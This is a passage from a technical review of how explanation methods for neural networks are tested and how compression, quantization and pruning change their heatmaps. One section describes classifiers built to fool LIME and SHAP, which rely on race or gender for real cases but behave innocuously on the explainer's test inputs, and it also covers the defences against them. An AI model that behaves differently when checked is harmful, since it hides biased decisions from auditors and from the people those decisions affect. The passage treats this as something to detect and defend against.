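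Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, the network had to tell whether a digit was missing its bottom half. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained and random networks, and it highlighted the espresso. The paper shows only example heatmaps, without similarity scores, but they are enough to establish that guided backpropagation does not fail the test on every task. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that if both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

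Test results also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scrambled three networks that locate objects in photographs and scored by eye how the explanations changed on 15 images. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on the compact EfficientDet-D0 and only 1 on Faster R-CNN, an older detector. EfficientDet-D0 lacks the type of unit that guided backpropagation modifies, so the method becomes the plain gradient there. Developers therefore have to repeat the test on the network design they ship.

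Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. Random noise gets about the best score possible, because two noise patterns have nothing in common. A method can therefore look better just by being noisier. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did poorly on randomization but beat plain gradients on a removal test. (Some of the team had also helped to develop LRP.)

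Their other argument concerns networks that testers have only partly scrambled. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the early layers and g the later ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful heatmap should score that pixel near zero both before and after testers scramble g, so some similarity between the two heatmaps is correct. In one of their photographs, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant throughout. This objection no longer holds once φ is random too.

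*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that a new method called SplitLRP produced nearly identical heatmaps after the model's last three layers were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity is expected, which complicates the result, but those layers turn visual patterns into a class, and a correlation that high suggests that they barely affect the explanation.

The choice of similarity measure can also decide the outcome. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested a medical image classifier with about 250,000 parameters, designed for 8-bit arithmetic. Its built-in heatmaps score 196 patches of each image. After full randomization, the old and new heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical proportions, so the method appeared to fail. But it passed on two other measures, with a rank correlation of −0.163 and an overlap of 0.109 between the top tenths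 of patches, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, scores of (5, 6, 5) and (6, 5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the highest score is on a different patch in each.

Reporting several measures is an easy remedy. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does this for a new heatmap method on 100 photographs. After full randomization, the correlation was 0.278 and the overlap between highlighted regions was only 0.042. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) credits Hedström and colleagues with another refinement, which averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them steadier.

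These checks are fairly easy to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient × input and LRP pass by comparing the gradients for all classes and setting pixels to zero where the chosen class did not win. This change may well improve the heatmaps. A useless method could also pass, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would produce a completely new pattern for every set of weights. Sarpong and Commey therefore call these checks necessary but not sufficient. Failure is more informative if the whole network is random and the task makes the trained network rely on different parts of the input than a random one does. It is then a good reason to reject the method for that kind of network.

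### Planting the cause

Randomization tests whether an explanation depends on the model, but not whether it identifies the right input. Testing that requires a model whose reason for its decisions is known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its X-rays. Because the centre sees more cancer than a general hospital, a network could learn to diagnose from the stamp. A heatmap should reveal this, but testers can't check whether it does unless they already know about the stamp.

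One benchmark deliberately creates a shortcut for the network to learn. It starts with photographs of two similar bird species and assigns each photograph a new label by coin toss, so the species no longer predicts the label. Then it alters only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images is less than one in 10⁴³, so a network that accurate must be using the alteration.

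The score is the share of the attribution that falls in the altered region R:

share = Σ |φᵢ| over inputs in R ÷ Σ |φᵢ| over all inputs

It should be close to 1. The same region also counts in photographs without the watermark, because its absence is a legitimate reason for a negative decision.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which passed 95% accuracy, and tested five attribution methods on them. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. No method consistently came near 100%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, so explanations of negative decisions are especially doubtful. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

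The results for text were worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it was clearly using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select words and then classify from those words alone found the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version of the test, some of these models also selected articles that had no connection with the label.

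A network may not use every feature planted in its training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy by using the planted objects at the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre. An explanation that left out the central objects would have been correct, but a tester who assumed the network used every planted object would have marked it wrong. *AttributionLab* therefore designs the network as well as the data, and *XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs artificial data with handcrafted models. This makes the right answer certain, but a handcrafted network may not behave like a trained one.

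A more recent benchmark has a milder form of this problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape had the same range of backgrounds, and the networks named about 99% of the shapes correctly. The background cannot explain this accuracy, so a heatmap that highlights it is wrong. But the benchmark treats the whole shape as the right answer, and a network might recognize a triangle from one corner.

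Domeniconi and colleagues used these images to test the removal metrics. Average Drop agreed least with the known answers. This common metric keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much the model's confidence falls. A heatmap that highlights everything gets a perfect score because nothing is removed.

Results on planted cues may not carry over to natural ones. A watermark has a sharp border and a known position, while the signs of a disease may be faint, spread out and mixed with other features. A benchmark's design can also favour a particular method, as some removal tests do. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) found that KernelSHAP came first on a benchmark that defines importance by deleting parts of an image, which is also how KernelSHAP computes its scores. KernelSHAP no longer came first on artificial birds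 when the test repainted or retextured their parts instead of deleting them.

More realistic planted cues narrow the gap between these tests and real scans. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) uses generative models to add a lifelike lesion to a chosen part of a healthy scan, leaving the rest unchanged. The lesion looks much more like a cue a doctor would use, and its exact location is known. Real disease has no such exact outline, so a good score on these images is only moderate evidence about real scans.

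Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model, in which developers train a similar model on a planted feature, such as a watermark, and check whether their explanation method finds it. For an edge device, the dry run should include compression and conversion, because the method has to work on the compressed, converted model. A method that misses a watermark that fully determines the decision is a poor choice for finding unknown shortcuts. Passing the test justifies trying the method on natural data, where it may still fail.

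### Models built to mislead the explainer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a developer who wants to hide what a model relies on, unlike one who plants a watermark for the explanation to find. Using data on reoffending, violent crime and credit, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race or gender alone for real cases and something harmless for the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create. Because they wrote the rule, they knew that a faithful explanation had to put race or gender first. Rawal and colleagues later tested AXE on classifiers of this kind.

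Under the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in every test case on two datasets and in 91% of cases on the third. In 84 to 100% of cases, SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first. The models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased models. Those built to fool SHAP matched the biased models in only 75 to 91% of cases, so SHAP was harder to fool.

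LIME and SHAP had described the models' behaviour on the artificial copies fairly well, but credit decisions are made about real applicants. Hsia and colleagues exploited the same difference between test inputs and real ones when they built the test wrapper to inflate removal scores.

The obvious defence is to make the copies realistic. When SHAP mixes values from different records, it can pair a large house with a tiny price, which lets a model detect the test. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes versions of LIME and SHAP that generate more plausible records. Its title refers to the scandal over cars that recognized emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes related versions of SHAP that also resist the attack.

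Realistic copies share a drawback with the real records that AXE uses. If a motor always runs hot when it vibrates, neither will include a case of vibration without heat. A test that is better protected against deception can therefore be worse at separating causes that occur together.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a method that checks for signs that a model treats artificial records differently from real ones, then repairs the explanation. The method worked on several real datasets, and worked better for SHAP than for LIME. It needs realistic records, which can be expensive to collect, though a device that logs its inputs would already have some. The experiments did not include a model that treats artificial records differently only occasionally, which would be harder to detect.

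In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original attack and tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product resisted the attack better than either method alone. However, the models were designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not build one to fool the combination. Resisting a known deception is therefore weak evidence that a method would resist a new one, but a method that fails even the known test should not be the only check on a supplier with something to hide.

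Even a method that passes all these tests can give a bad explanation of a particular decision. One example is a method that only reports the motor detector's weights. Its output changes when someone scrambles them. If temperature alone determines the labels in the training data, a detector that has learned this puts its weight on temperature, and the method reports it. Artificial copies cannot distort the method's output because it doesn't use any. Yet when only temperature and current are high, the method ranks vibration joint first among the reasons for the deployed detector's alarm.

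## What compression does to explanations

The motor detectors take three readings of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible inputs. The reference model (4v + 2t + c) and the deployed model (3v + 3t + c) give the same verdict on six of them. They disagree on (1, 0, 0), where the reference model scores 4 and the deployed model scores 3, and on (0, 1, 1), where the reference model scores 3 and the deployed model scores 4. The two models have the same accuracy on any test set that contains neither of these inputs.

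But the two models follow different rules. The reference model raises the alarm exactly when v is 1, because vibration alone reaches the threshold of 4, while temperature and current together reach only 3. The deployed model raises it whenever any two readings are high. Suppose all three are high, so that both models score 7. Without the vibration, the reference model would score 3 and give no alarm, but the deployed model would score 4 and still give one. So "There would have been no alarm without the vibration" is true of the reference model but false of the deployed one. With a baseline of zero, the SHAP scores for the alarm itself (1 for on, 0 for off) are (1, 0, 0) for the reference model and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for the deployed one.

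Faithful explanations of these two models have to differ. A tester who used the reference model's explanation as the standard would give a lower score to the correct explanation of the deployed model and a full score to an old explanation that no longer applies. Similarity to the reference model's explanation and faithfulness to the deployed model are separate measurements, and several apparent contradictions in the research come from comparing results for one with results for the other.

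### Heatmaps that drift off the object

An image network has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers compare heatmaps before and after compression. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe their paper, *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, as the first demonstration that compression distorts heatmaps even when the predicted label stays the same. They trained a version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, to name the objects in everyday photographs. Then they shrank it by distillation, by structured pruning and by unstructured pruning, and drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs in which people had outlined the objects.

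Two scores measure how well the heatmaps match the outline. The overlap score is the percentage chance that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher heatmap value than a random pixel outside it, so 50 is no better than guessing. The pointing score is the share of heatmaps whose highest value lies inside the outline. The last two columns give results for a remedy that trains the compressed network to match the full network's heatmaps.

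| Network | Parameters (millions) | Overlap | Pointing | Overlap, matched | Pointing, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15.22 | 88.8 | 80.2 | – | – |
| Distilled | 0.29 | 78.7 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 79.1 |
| Structured pruning | 3.27 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 |
| Unstructured pruning | 0.53 | 84.1 | 75.4 | 88.5 | 79.3 |

The scores count only photographs that the network classified correctly, so each row averages over a different set. The compressed networks were also less accurate overall. Mean average precision, a measure of accuracy for photographs with several objects, fell from 91.8 to 76.9 with distillation. A second experiment, on the large ImageNet collection, is closer to the motor's situation. Removing 60% of the weights left accuracy almost unchanged (73.37% to 73.31%) but lowered the overlap score from 81.6 to 76.0. The pointing score hardly changed.

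Overlap with a human outline measures plausibility. The heatmap that exposed the husky classifier's reliance on snow would score badly on this measure, although it was correct. Park and colleagues conclude that compressed networks use the wrong parts of the image, and they suggest that a network with less capacity falls back on shortcuts. They may well be right, but a low overlap score could also mean that the network still uses the object and Grad-CAM has become worse at showing it. The outlines cannot distinguish these cases because they record only where the object is.

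### Training a network to keep its heatmaps

The remedy adds a penalty to the usual training loss L while the compressed network is being retrained:

L_total = L + β Σⱼ ‖ Mₛ⁽ʲ⁾/‖Mₛ⁽ʲ⁾‖ − Mₜ⁽ʲ⁾/‖Mₜ⁽ʲ⁾‖ ‖

Mₛ⁽ʲ⁾ is the compressed network's heatmap at layer j, Mₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the full network's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each heatmap by its length makes the penalty depend on the heatmaps' patterns, not their overall brightness. Park and colleagues applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer, for the class the full network ranked first. The version in the table also drops random channels from the heatmaps during training, to discourage superficial imitation.

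With matching, all three compressed networks came within one point of the full network's overlap score. They also became more accurate, with the structurally pruned network's mean average precision rising from 83.8 to 89.1. A developer who has to retrain anyway can get these improvements with little extra effort.

When a small network is trained to match the full network's heatmaps, a close match mainly shows that the training worked. It is harder to tell whether the small network kept the full network's reasons. Grad-CAM also sums many channels into one heatmap, so different channels can produce the same heatmap. Suppose the full network recognizes bicycles with one channel for wheels and another for frames. A small network with a single channel for thin dark lines could produce the same heatmap on every bicycle in the training set, and then mistake a railing for a bicycle.

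Some of the evidence does point to more than imitation, because heatmaps from methods not used in the training also improved. For the distilled network, the pointing score of LRP rose from 53.4 to 64.1, close to the full network's 65.5, though its overlap score regained only about half of what it had lost. Park and colleagues also ran ROAR, which removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains, and a matched network did almost as well as the full one. However, ROAR trained a separate classifier on the altered photographs, so it shows that the heatmaps mark useful pixels, not that the compressed network uses them. Matching probably keeps the network responding to roughly the same parts of each image, but no experiment in the paper tests whether it responds to the same features there.

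Park and colleagues warn that their method could create a false sense of security. Their example is a wearable monitor that wrongly declares someone healthy and gives a convincing explanation. Attribution matching makes that risk slightly worse in one respect, because training removes the odd-looking heatmaps that might have made a doctor suspicious.

### Five networks at 8 and 4 bits

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* examines quantization in five well-known image networks, using two small tasks. One had 1,250 photographs of pizza or steak, and the other had 1,000 photographs from a Bangladeshi vehicle collection labelled "bike" or "bicycle". The researchers quantized each trained network's weights to 8 and 4 bits without retraining, then compared Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps from each quantized copy with those from the reference model. The table gives the average correlation, where 1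 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relation.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

DenseNet161's LIME heatmaps barely changed at 8 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's kept little of their original pattern. A second measure compares the top fifth of the pixels in the original and 8-bit heatmaps, dividing the area the two selections share by the total area they cover. DenseNet161 scored 0.799 and EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.143, which is close to the score of about 0.11 expected from two random selections of the same size.

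The paper attributes DenseNet161's stability to its dense connections, which pass each layer's output to many later layers. This is a guess, because the experiment included only one network of each design. Size could also explain the difference, since the two networks that changed most are the two smallest. They are also the ones a developer is most likely to put on a phone. The experiment rounded only the weights. A microcontroller that does all its arithmetic in integers also rounds the intermediate results, which could change the heatmaps further.

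Although some heatmaps changed this much, deletion and insertion scores mostly stayed close to their original values. The paper reports the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a larger gap is better. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME heatmaps, the gap fell from 0.156 at full precision to 0.141 at 4 bits. For DenseNet161's Grad-CAM heatmaps, it fell from 0.368 to 0.364. But VGG19's LIME gap fell from 0.425 to 0.336, and MobileNetV2's rose from 0.056 to 0.125.

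These results are compatible because the two metrics measure different things. The correlation measures how closely a quantized model's heatmap matches the reference model's, while the removal scores measure how well each heatmap fits the model it explains. If the model changes and its heatmap changes with it, the correlation falls, but the removal score can stay the same.

Removal scores can also be equal for very different heatmaps. If either wheel is enough to identify a bicycle, a heatmap of the front wheel and one of the rear wheel will score about the same. The motor example is more extreme, because the reference model's attribution gets the best possible deletion score on the deployed model, which has a different rule. With all three readings high and a baseline of zero, removing inputs from the deployed model in the reference model's order (v, t, c) lowers its score from 7 to 4, 1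 and 0, and no other order lowers it faster.

Another problem with the photographs is that a classifier with only two options can be 50% confident with no evidence. DenseNet161's LIME deletion score was about 0.83 at every precision, which means its confidence stayed high for most of the deletion. The paper does not report what happens when pixels are deleted in random order, so it is unclear how much of each gap came from the heatmap.

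The paper interprets these scores in two conflicting ways. In its discussion of faithfulness, it infers that quantization did not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions, but it concludes that quantization can substantially alter how a model reaches its decisions. The removal scores support a more modest claim, that the heatmaps describe the quantized models about as well, or as badly, as the original heatmaps described the reference models.

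Scoring both heatmaps on the quantized model can help show whether it relies on different pixels than the reference model. If its own heatmap scores clearly better than the reference model's, it does. A tie would leave the question mostly open, as the motor example shows.

### The photographs that changed label

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* also reports separate results for photographs that the reference model classified correctly and the quantized model got wrong. At 8 bits, the average correlation between the two models' Grad-CAM heatmaps was negative for every network, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 on the food photographs and from −0.36 to −0.11 on the vehicles. The results at 4 bits were similar. The top fifths of the heatmaps generally overlapped by less than 0.12, about what chance would give. The paper concludes that when quantization causes an error, the model has usually switched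 to different parts of the image.

That is plausible, but Grad-CAM could produce much of this pattern on its own. It explains one class at a time and discards negative values. Suppose a network's score for steak is its score for pizza with the sign reversed. The pizza heatmap then keeps the regions that favour pizza, and the steak heatmap keeps the regions that count against pizza. The two heatmaps don't overlap, even if they come from the same network and photograph. So if each heatmap explained the label its own model chose, we would expect a negative correlation whether or not the models relied on different regions.

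Drawing both heatmaps for the same class would remove this effect. If they still disagreed, the paper's interpretation would be much stronger. A tiny change in score can also change the label of a photograph near the boundary between two classes, without any new evidence. The deployed motor detector misses (1, 0, 0) by a single point.

### Noise between two runs of LIME

A changed heatmap is evidence of a changed model only if the explanation method repeatedly produces the same heatmap for an unchanged model. LIME often doesn't, because it bases each explanation on a random set of altered copies of the input. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset. Each run selected five features, but only three appeared consistently, and their order varied. *GLIME* (2023) shows two clearly different LIME heatmaps for the same photograph, produced with different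 random seeds (the numbers that start a random sequence), even though each heatmap used 16,384 altered copies. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that using fewer copies saves time but makes the inconsistency worse.

The noise is sometimes modest. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, using the same regions each time. The rankings of the top ten regions had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs.

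The obvious control is to run LIME several times on the same model. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) gives a suitable measure for R runs on one image:

consistency = 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(ξₐ, ξ_b), over all pairs of runs with a < b

where ξₐ is the list of region scores from run a and ρ is the rank correlation. A tester can compute this for the reference model and for the deployed model, then check whether the heatmaps differ more between the models than between runs on one model.

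Repeat runs also show how much of a low correlation could be noise. If the noise in the two heatmaps is independent, then roughly

measured correlation = noise-free correlation × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeat runs on each model. Take EfficientNet-B0's 0.228. If repeat runs on each version correlated at 0.9, the noise-free correlation would be about 0.25, and quantization would have transformed the heatmaps. If they correlated at only 0.25, it would be about 0.91, and quantization would have changed very little.

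*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* reports no repeat runs, and gives neither the random seed nor the number of altered copies. Its other results offer some indirect evidence about LIME's noise. DenseNet161's 0.987 shows that LIME was not hopelessly noisy for every network, unless both models received the same random copies. But noise varies from network to network, so it could still have been heavy for EfficientNet-B0. The 8-bit and 4-bit heatmaps for EfficientNet-B0 had a correlation of only 0.162 with each other, so no two of its three versions had similar heatmaps. Either heavy noise or rounding that disturbs the network differently at each precision would produce this pattern. However, the 8-bit heatmaps were reliably closer to the reference model's than the 4-bit ones were, which is hard to explain if the noise was the same at both precisions.

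Grad-CAM draws no random samples, so its results are more reliable than LIME's. Its correlation of 0.670 for EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits must reflect some change in the network's activity or gradients. Quantization very probably altered what EfficientNet-B0 responds to, but the LIME figure of 0.228 does not reliably measure how much.

Even a noise-free LIME heatmap describes how a model treats altered copies, and quantization might change that without changing how the model treats ordinary photographs. Giving both models the same altered copies still helps, because any difference between the heatmaps then comes from the models. The tester can also skip the heatmaps and compare the models more directly by checking how often their outputs differ on those copies. For the motor, setting v to 0 when all three readings are high is enough to show that the models follow different rules.

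### Other evidence from quantized networks

Other studies have also found that heatmaps change while accuracy holds up. Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin, in *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*, compared four compact networks with their 8-bit versions on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points. The typical difference between heatmaps ranged from 29 to 97 greyscale brightness levels, out of a possible 255. Even on the 5% of photographs whose heatmaps differed most, the quantized networks' accuracy stayed within 2.7 points of the originals'.

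Their heatmaps came from EigenCAM, which shows the strongest overall pattern in the last layer's activity and uses no gradients. The sign of that pattern is mathematically arbitrary, so unless the software fixes it, nearly identical activity can give a heatmap in one network and its negative in the other. Some of the largest differences might therefore be artefacts.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that quantized networks can be easier to interpret, because their heatmaps located objects slightly better. The improvement was at most 0.106 percentage points, too small to matter, and locating objects is again a measure of plausibility. The removal scores were mixed. For MobileNetV3, quantization improved the deletion score from 7.6% to 1.5% but worsened the insertion score from 44.7% to 32.0%. A network that loses confidence more easily would show this combination regardless of how good its heatmaps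 were.

At 4 bits, the damage to explanations seems to depend on which layers are rounded. In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi quantized three networks one layer at a time, starting with the first, and compared the heatmaps with the originals after each step. The error in the network's internal activity grew mostly in the middle or later layers, but the heatmaps degraded most when the early layers were rounded. They therefore suggest keeping the early layers at higher precision. However, the early layers always went first, when the similarity was still perfect and had the most room to drop, so the idea should also be tested in the opposite order.

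LRP heatmaps changed less than those from Grad-CAM or integrated gradients in these experiments. This is a doubtful reason to prefer LRP, because several forms of it also changed too little when researchers scrambled the network's weights. Chung and colleagues call similarity to the original heatmap "fidelity", but that similarity does not show whether a heatmap is faithful to the quantized network.

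Other evidence does not depend on heatmaps. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) recorded the internal activity of a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) and grouped images that produced similar activity. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%. But a score for how well images of the same class, such as cats, stay in one group fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in the second-to-last layer and from 0.85 to 0.80 in the last. In ResNet-50, the grouping shifted even though accuracy stayed at 89.5%. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that quantization also changes how many neurons in a language model strongly influence the answer.

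This makes it hard to dismiss all the changed heatmaps as noise, but it does not show which part of an image caused a decision. A network's internal activity can also change while its decision rule stays the same. For example, doubling every weight in the motor detector, along with the threshold, would double all its internal numbers without changing any alarms.

### Pruned networks: changed but still faithful

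Studies of pruning come closer to separating the two measurements. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two networks for chest X-rays and photographs of skin, removing up to 95% of the weights. They compared each pruned network's Grad-CAM heatmaps with those of the unpruned network. Separately, they tested the heatmaps on the pruned network using AOPC, the removal score that measures the drop in confidence.

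Results depended mainly on the method used to choose which weights to remove. GraSP keeps the weights that help gradients flow during training. Its heatmaps diverged from the unpruned network's almost at once, but their AOPC stayed fairly steady even at high sparsity, when a large share of the weights had been removed, so by this measure they did not become much less faithful. SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, preserved similarity best at high sparsity, and its AOPC also stayed fairly steady. Removing the smallest weights worked well at first, but both similarity and AOPC collapsed at high sparsity.

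The heatmaps collapsed because Grad-CAM weights its maps by gradients, which had almost vanished. After the smallest 95% of all the weights were pruned, 99 to 100% of those gradients were almost zero, compared with 28 to 66% in the unpruned networks. The last layer was still active, so the network still responded to the X-ray, but small changes in that response hardly affected the diagnosis. Accuracy had collapsed too, so a blank heatmap may fairly describe a network that has nearly stopped using the image.

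Accuracy generally fell earlier for rare diseases than for common ones, but the heatmap scores showed no such pattern. A clinic therefore can't rely on those scores to find out which diagnoses have become less accurate. It needs the accuracy for each disease.

Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, reached a similar result with networks that label the parts of a scene or estimate distances. Removal scores stayed largely stable until about 90% of the weights had been removed, although they fell sooner with structured pruning. This need not conflict with the damage that Park and colleagues found, because the two studies used different tests. Park and colleagues compared heatmaps with human outlines and with the full network's heatmaps, whereas Demetriou and colleagues tested them on the pruned networks, and a heatmap can do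 badly on the first test but well on the second. Demetriou and colleagues used a different network design for each pruning method, so their comparison between methods is less reliable.

### Retraining and fragile networks

Developers usually retrain a network after pruning it, which also changes the network. Khalid and colleagues retrained after SNIP and GraSP but not after the other two methods, and they acknowledge that this could account for some of the differences. GraSP's early change in heatmaps might have appeared in an unpruned network that was trained a second time.

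Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, included the missing control, an unpruned copy of a vision transformer retrained in the same way as several pruned versions. Retraining alone raised the network's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 and its insertion score from 0.60 to 0.71. On most of Zhang's measures of neurons, internal features and heatmaps, retraining had at least as large an effect as pruning 70% of the weights. Researchers who compare the original network with a pruned, retrained one can therefore attribute to pruning a change that retraining caused.

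Zhang also found that pruning can improve a deletion score while making the heatmap worse. The original network scored 0.216, where lower is better, and after 90% pruning and retraining it scored 0.084. When Zhang deleted pixels in random order instead, the original network scored 0.394 and the pruned one 0.093. The pruned network lost confidence whichever pixels were deleted, and its heatmap did hardly better than a random ranking.

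This casts some doubt on reports that pruning makes explanations more faithful. *Smaller is Better* (2025) makes that claim for networks in vehicles, because removing the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy more steeply after pruning. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports smaller gains that depend on the explanation method. Plain gradients improved most at around 20% pruning, while integrated gradients needed more pruning. Background noise began to return to the heatmaps at 50% pruning.

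Light pruning may improve explanations, for example by removing weights that respond to irrelevant texture. But in Zhang's experiments, pruning 10 to 50% of the weights barely changed the deletion score, which was 0.205 or 0.206, compared with 0.210 in the retrained control. A steeper fall in accuracy when the highlighted pixels are removed is good evidence for a heatmap only if removing the same number of random pixels does not cause a similar fall.

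## Producing and testing explanations within a device's limits

A random-order control doubles the number of model runs in a removal test. A server can easily handle the extra runs, but on a phone or a factory camera they use resources the device needs for its normal work. Most explanation methods have the same problem because they need far more computation than the decision they explain, and some also need software that the device doesn't have.

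### What each method needs

A decision takes one forward pass, in which the network computes its layers in order from input to output. Once later layers have used a layer's results, called activations, the device can reuse the memory that held them. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, from output to input, which needs the activations again, so the device has to store them or recompute them.

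| Method | What it needs | Passes per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map (CAM) | Last layer's maps and weights | 1 forward |
| Grad-CAM | The same maps, and gradients through the final layers | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Plain gradient | Activations from the whole network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | The same, at every step | 200 to 1,000 of each |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Inputs and outputs only | Often over 1,000 forward |

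The range for integrated gradients comes from *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023). The figure for LIME and SHAP comes from *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026).

CAM, a predecessor of Grad-CAM, works on networks that end by averaging each feature map and computing each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In such a network, the gradient that Grad-CAM computes for a map equals the map's weight for that class divided by the number of cells in the map. The device can therefore read the weight from memory and skip the backward pass.

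The software on a device often has no backward pass. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually freeze a trained model into a file that holds only the forward calculation and its parameters. Their tool reads such a file, adds the missing backward calculation, and saves the model and a SHAP-style explainer together, which makes it harder to explain the wrong model by accident. However, they tested the tool on servers at 32 and 16 bits, not with the integer arithmetic of a microcontroller. In a user study, people compared its pictures with those of the standard SHAP software and judged them equally good at least 99.4% of the time. This shows that the tool reproduces SHAP's pictures well, but not that either set is faithful.

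A developer who can't run a backward pass can also estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time slightly and running the model again. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) does this for a five-input model built from decision trees. The six runs took 0.16 ms, compared with 1.10 ms for a version of SHAP designed for trees and 24.4 ms for LIME. But a tree's output is flat between thresholds, so changing an input by 0.01 has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. Rounded arithmetic creates similar flat steps. The method also scales badly, because a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values and would need one run for each.

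### An example at 50 ms per run

Suppose a camera on a production line takes 50 ms to run its network once. Nudging each value in that photograph in turn would take just over two hours. LIME with 1,000 altered copies would take 50 seconds, long enough for the camera to inspect 1,000 products. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, integrated gradients with 200 steps would take 30 seconds.

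Testing a finished heatmap takes much less time than producing one with LIME. Deletion and insertion with 20 steps each need about 40 runs, or 2 seconds per image, and a random-order control adds another 2 seconds. For 1,000 test images, the tests and control together take a little over an hour, while producing the LIME heatmaps takes about 14 hours. Ten repeats to measure LIME's noise would take nearly six days, so a developer would probably use a smaller sample for that. All of this can be done on a workbench before release, but it is much harder to fit a slow explanation in when the device is making a decision.

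*XAI-on-RAN* (2025), which deals with controllers for mobile phone networks, divides that moment into three parts:

total time = time to decide + time to explain + time to communicate

A device's control loops allow roughly 10 to 100 ms for everything, including the explanation. Reading a network's attention weights typically adds less than 10% to the decision time, whereas integrated gradients needs another pass through the network for every step. However, attention did badly in the beer-review test. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) notes that many devices can barely keep up with live video, so even one full backward pass can make them drop frames.

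Energy is also a limit. On a battery-powered sensor that makes one decision a minute, a single LIME explanation would take as many model runs as almost 17 hours of decisions.

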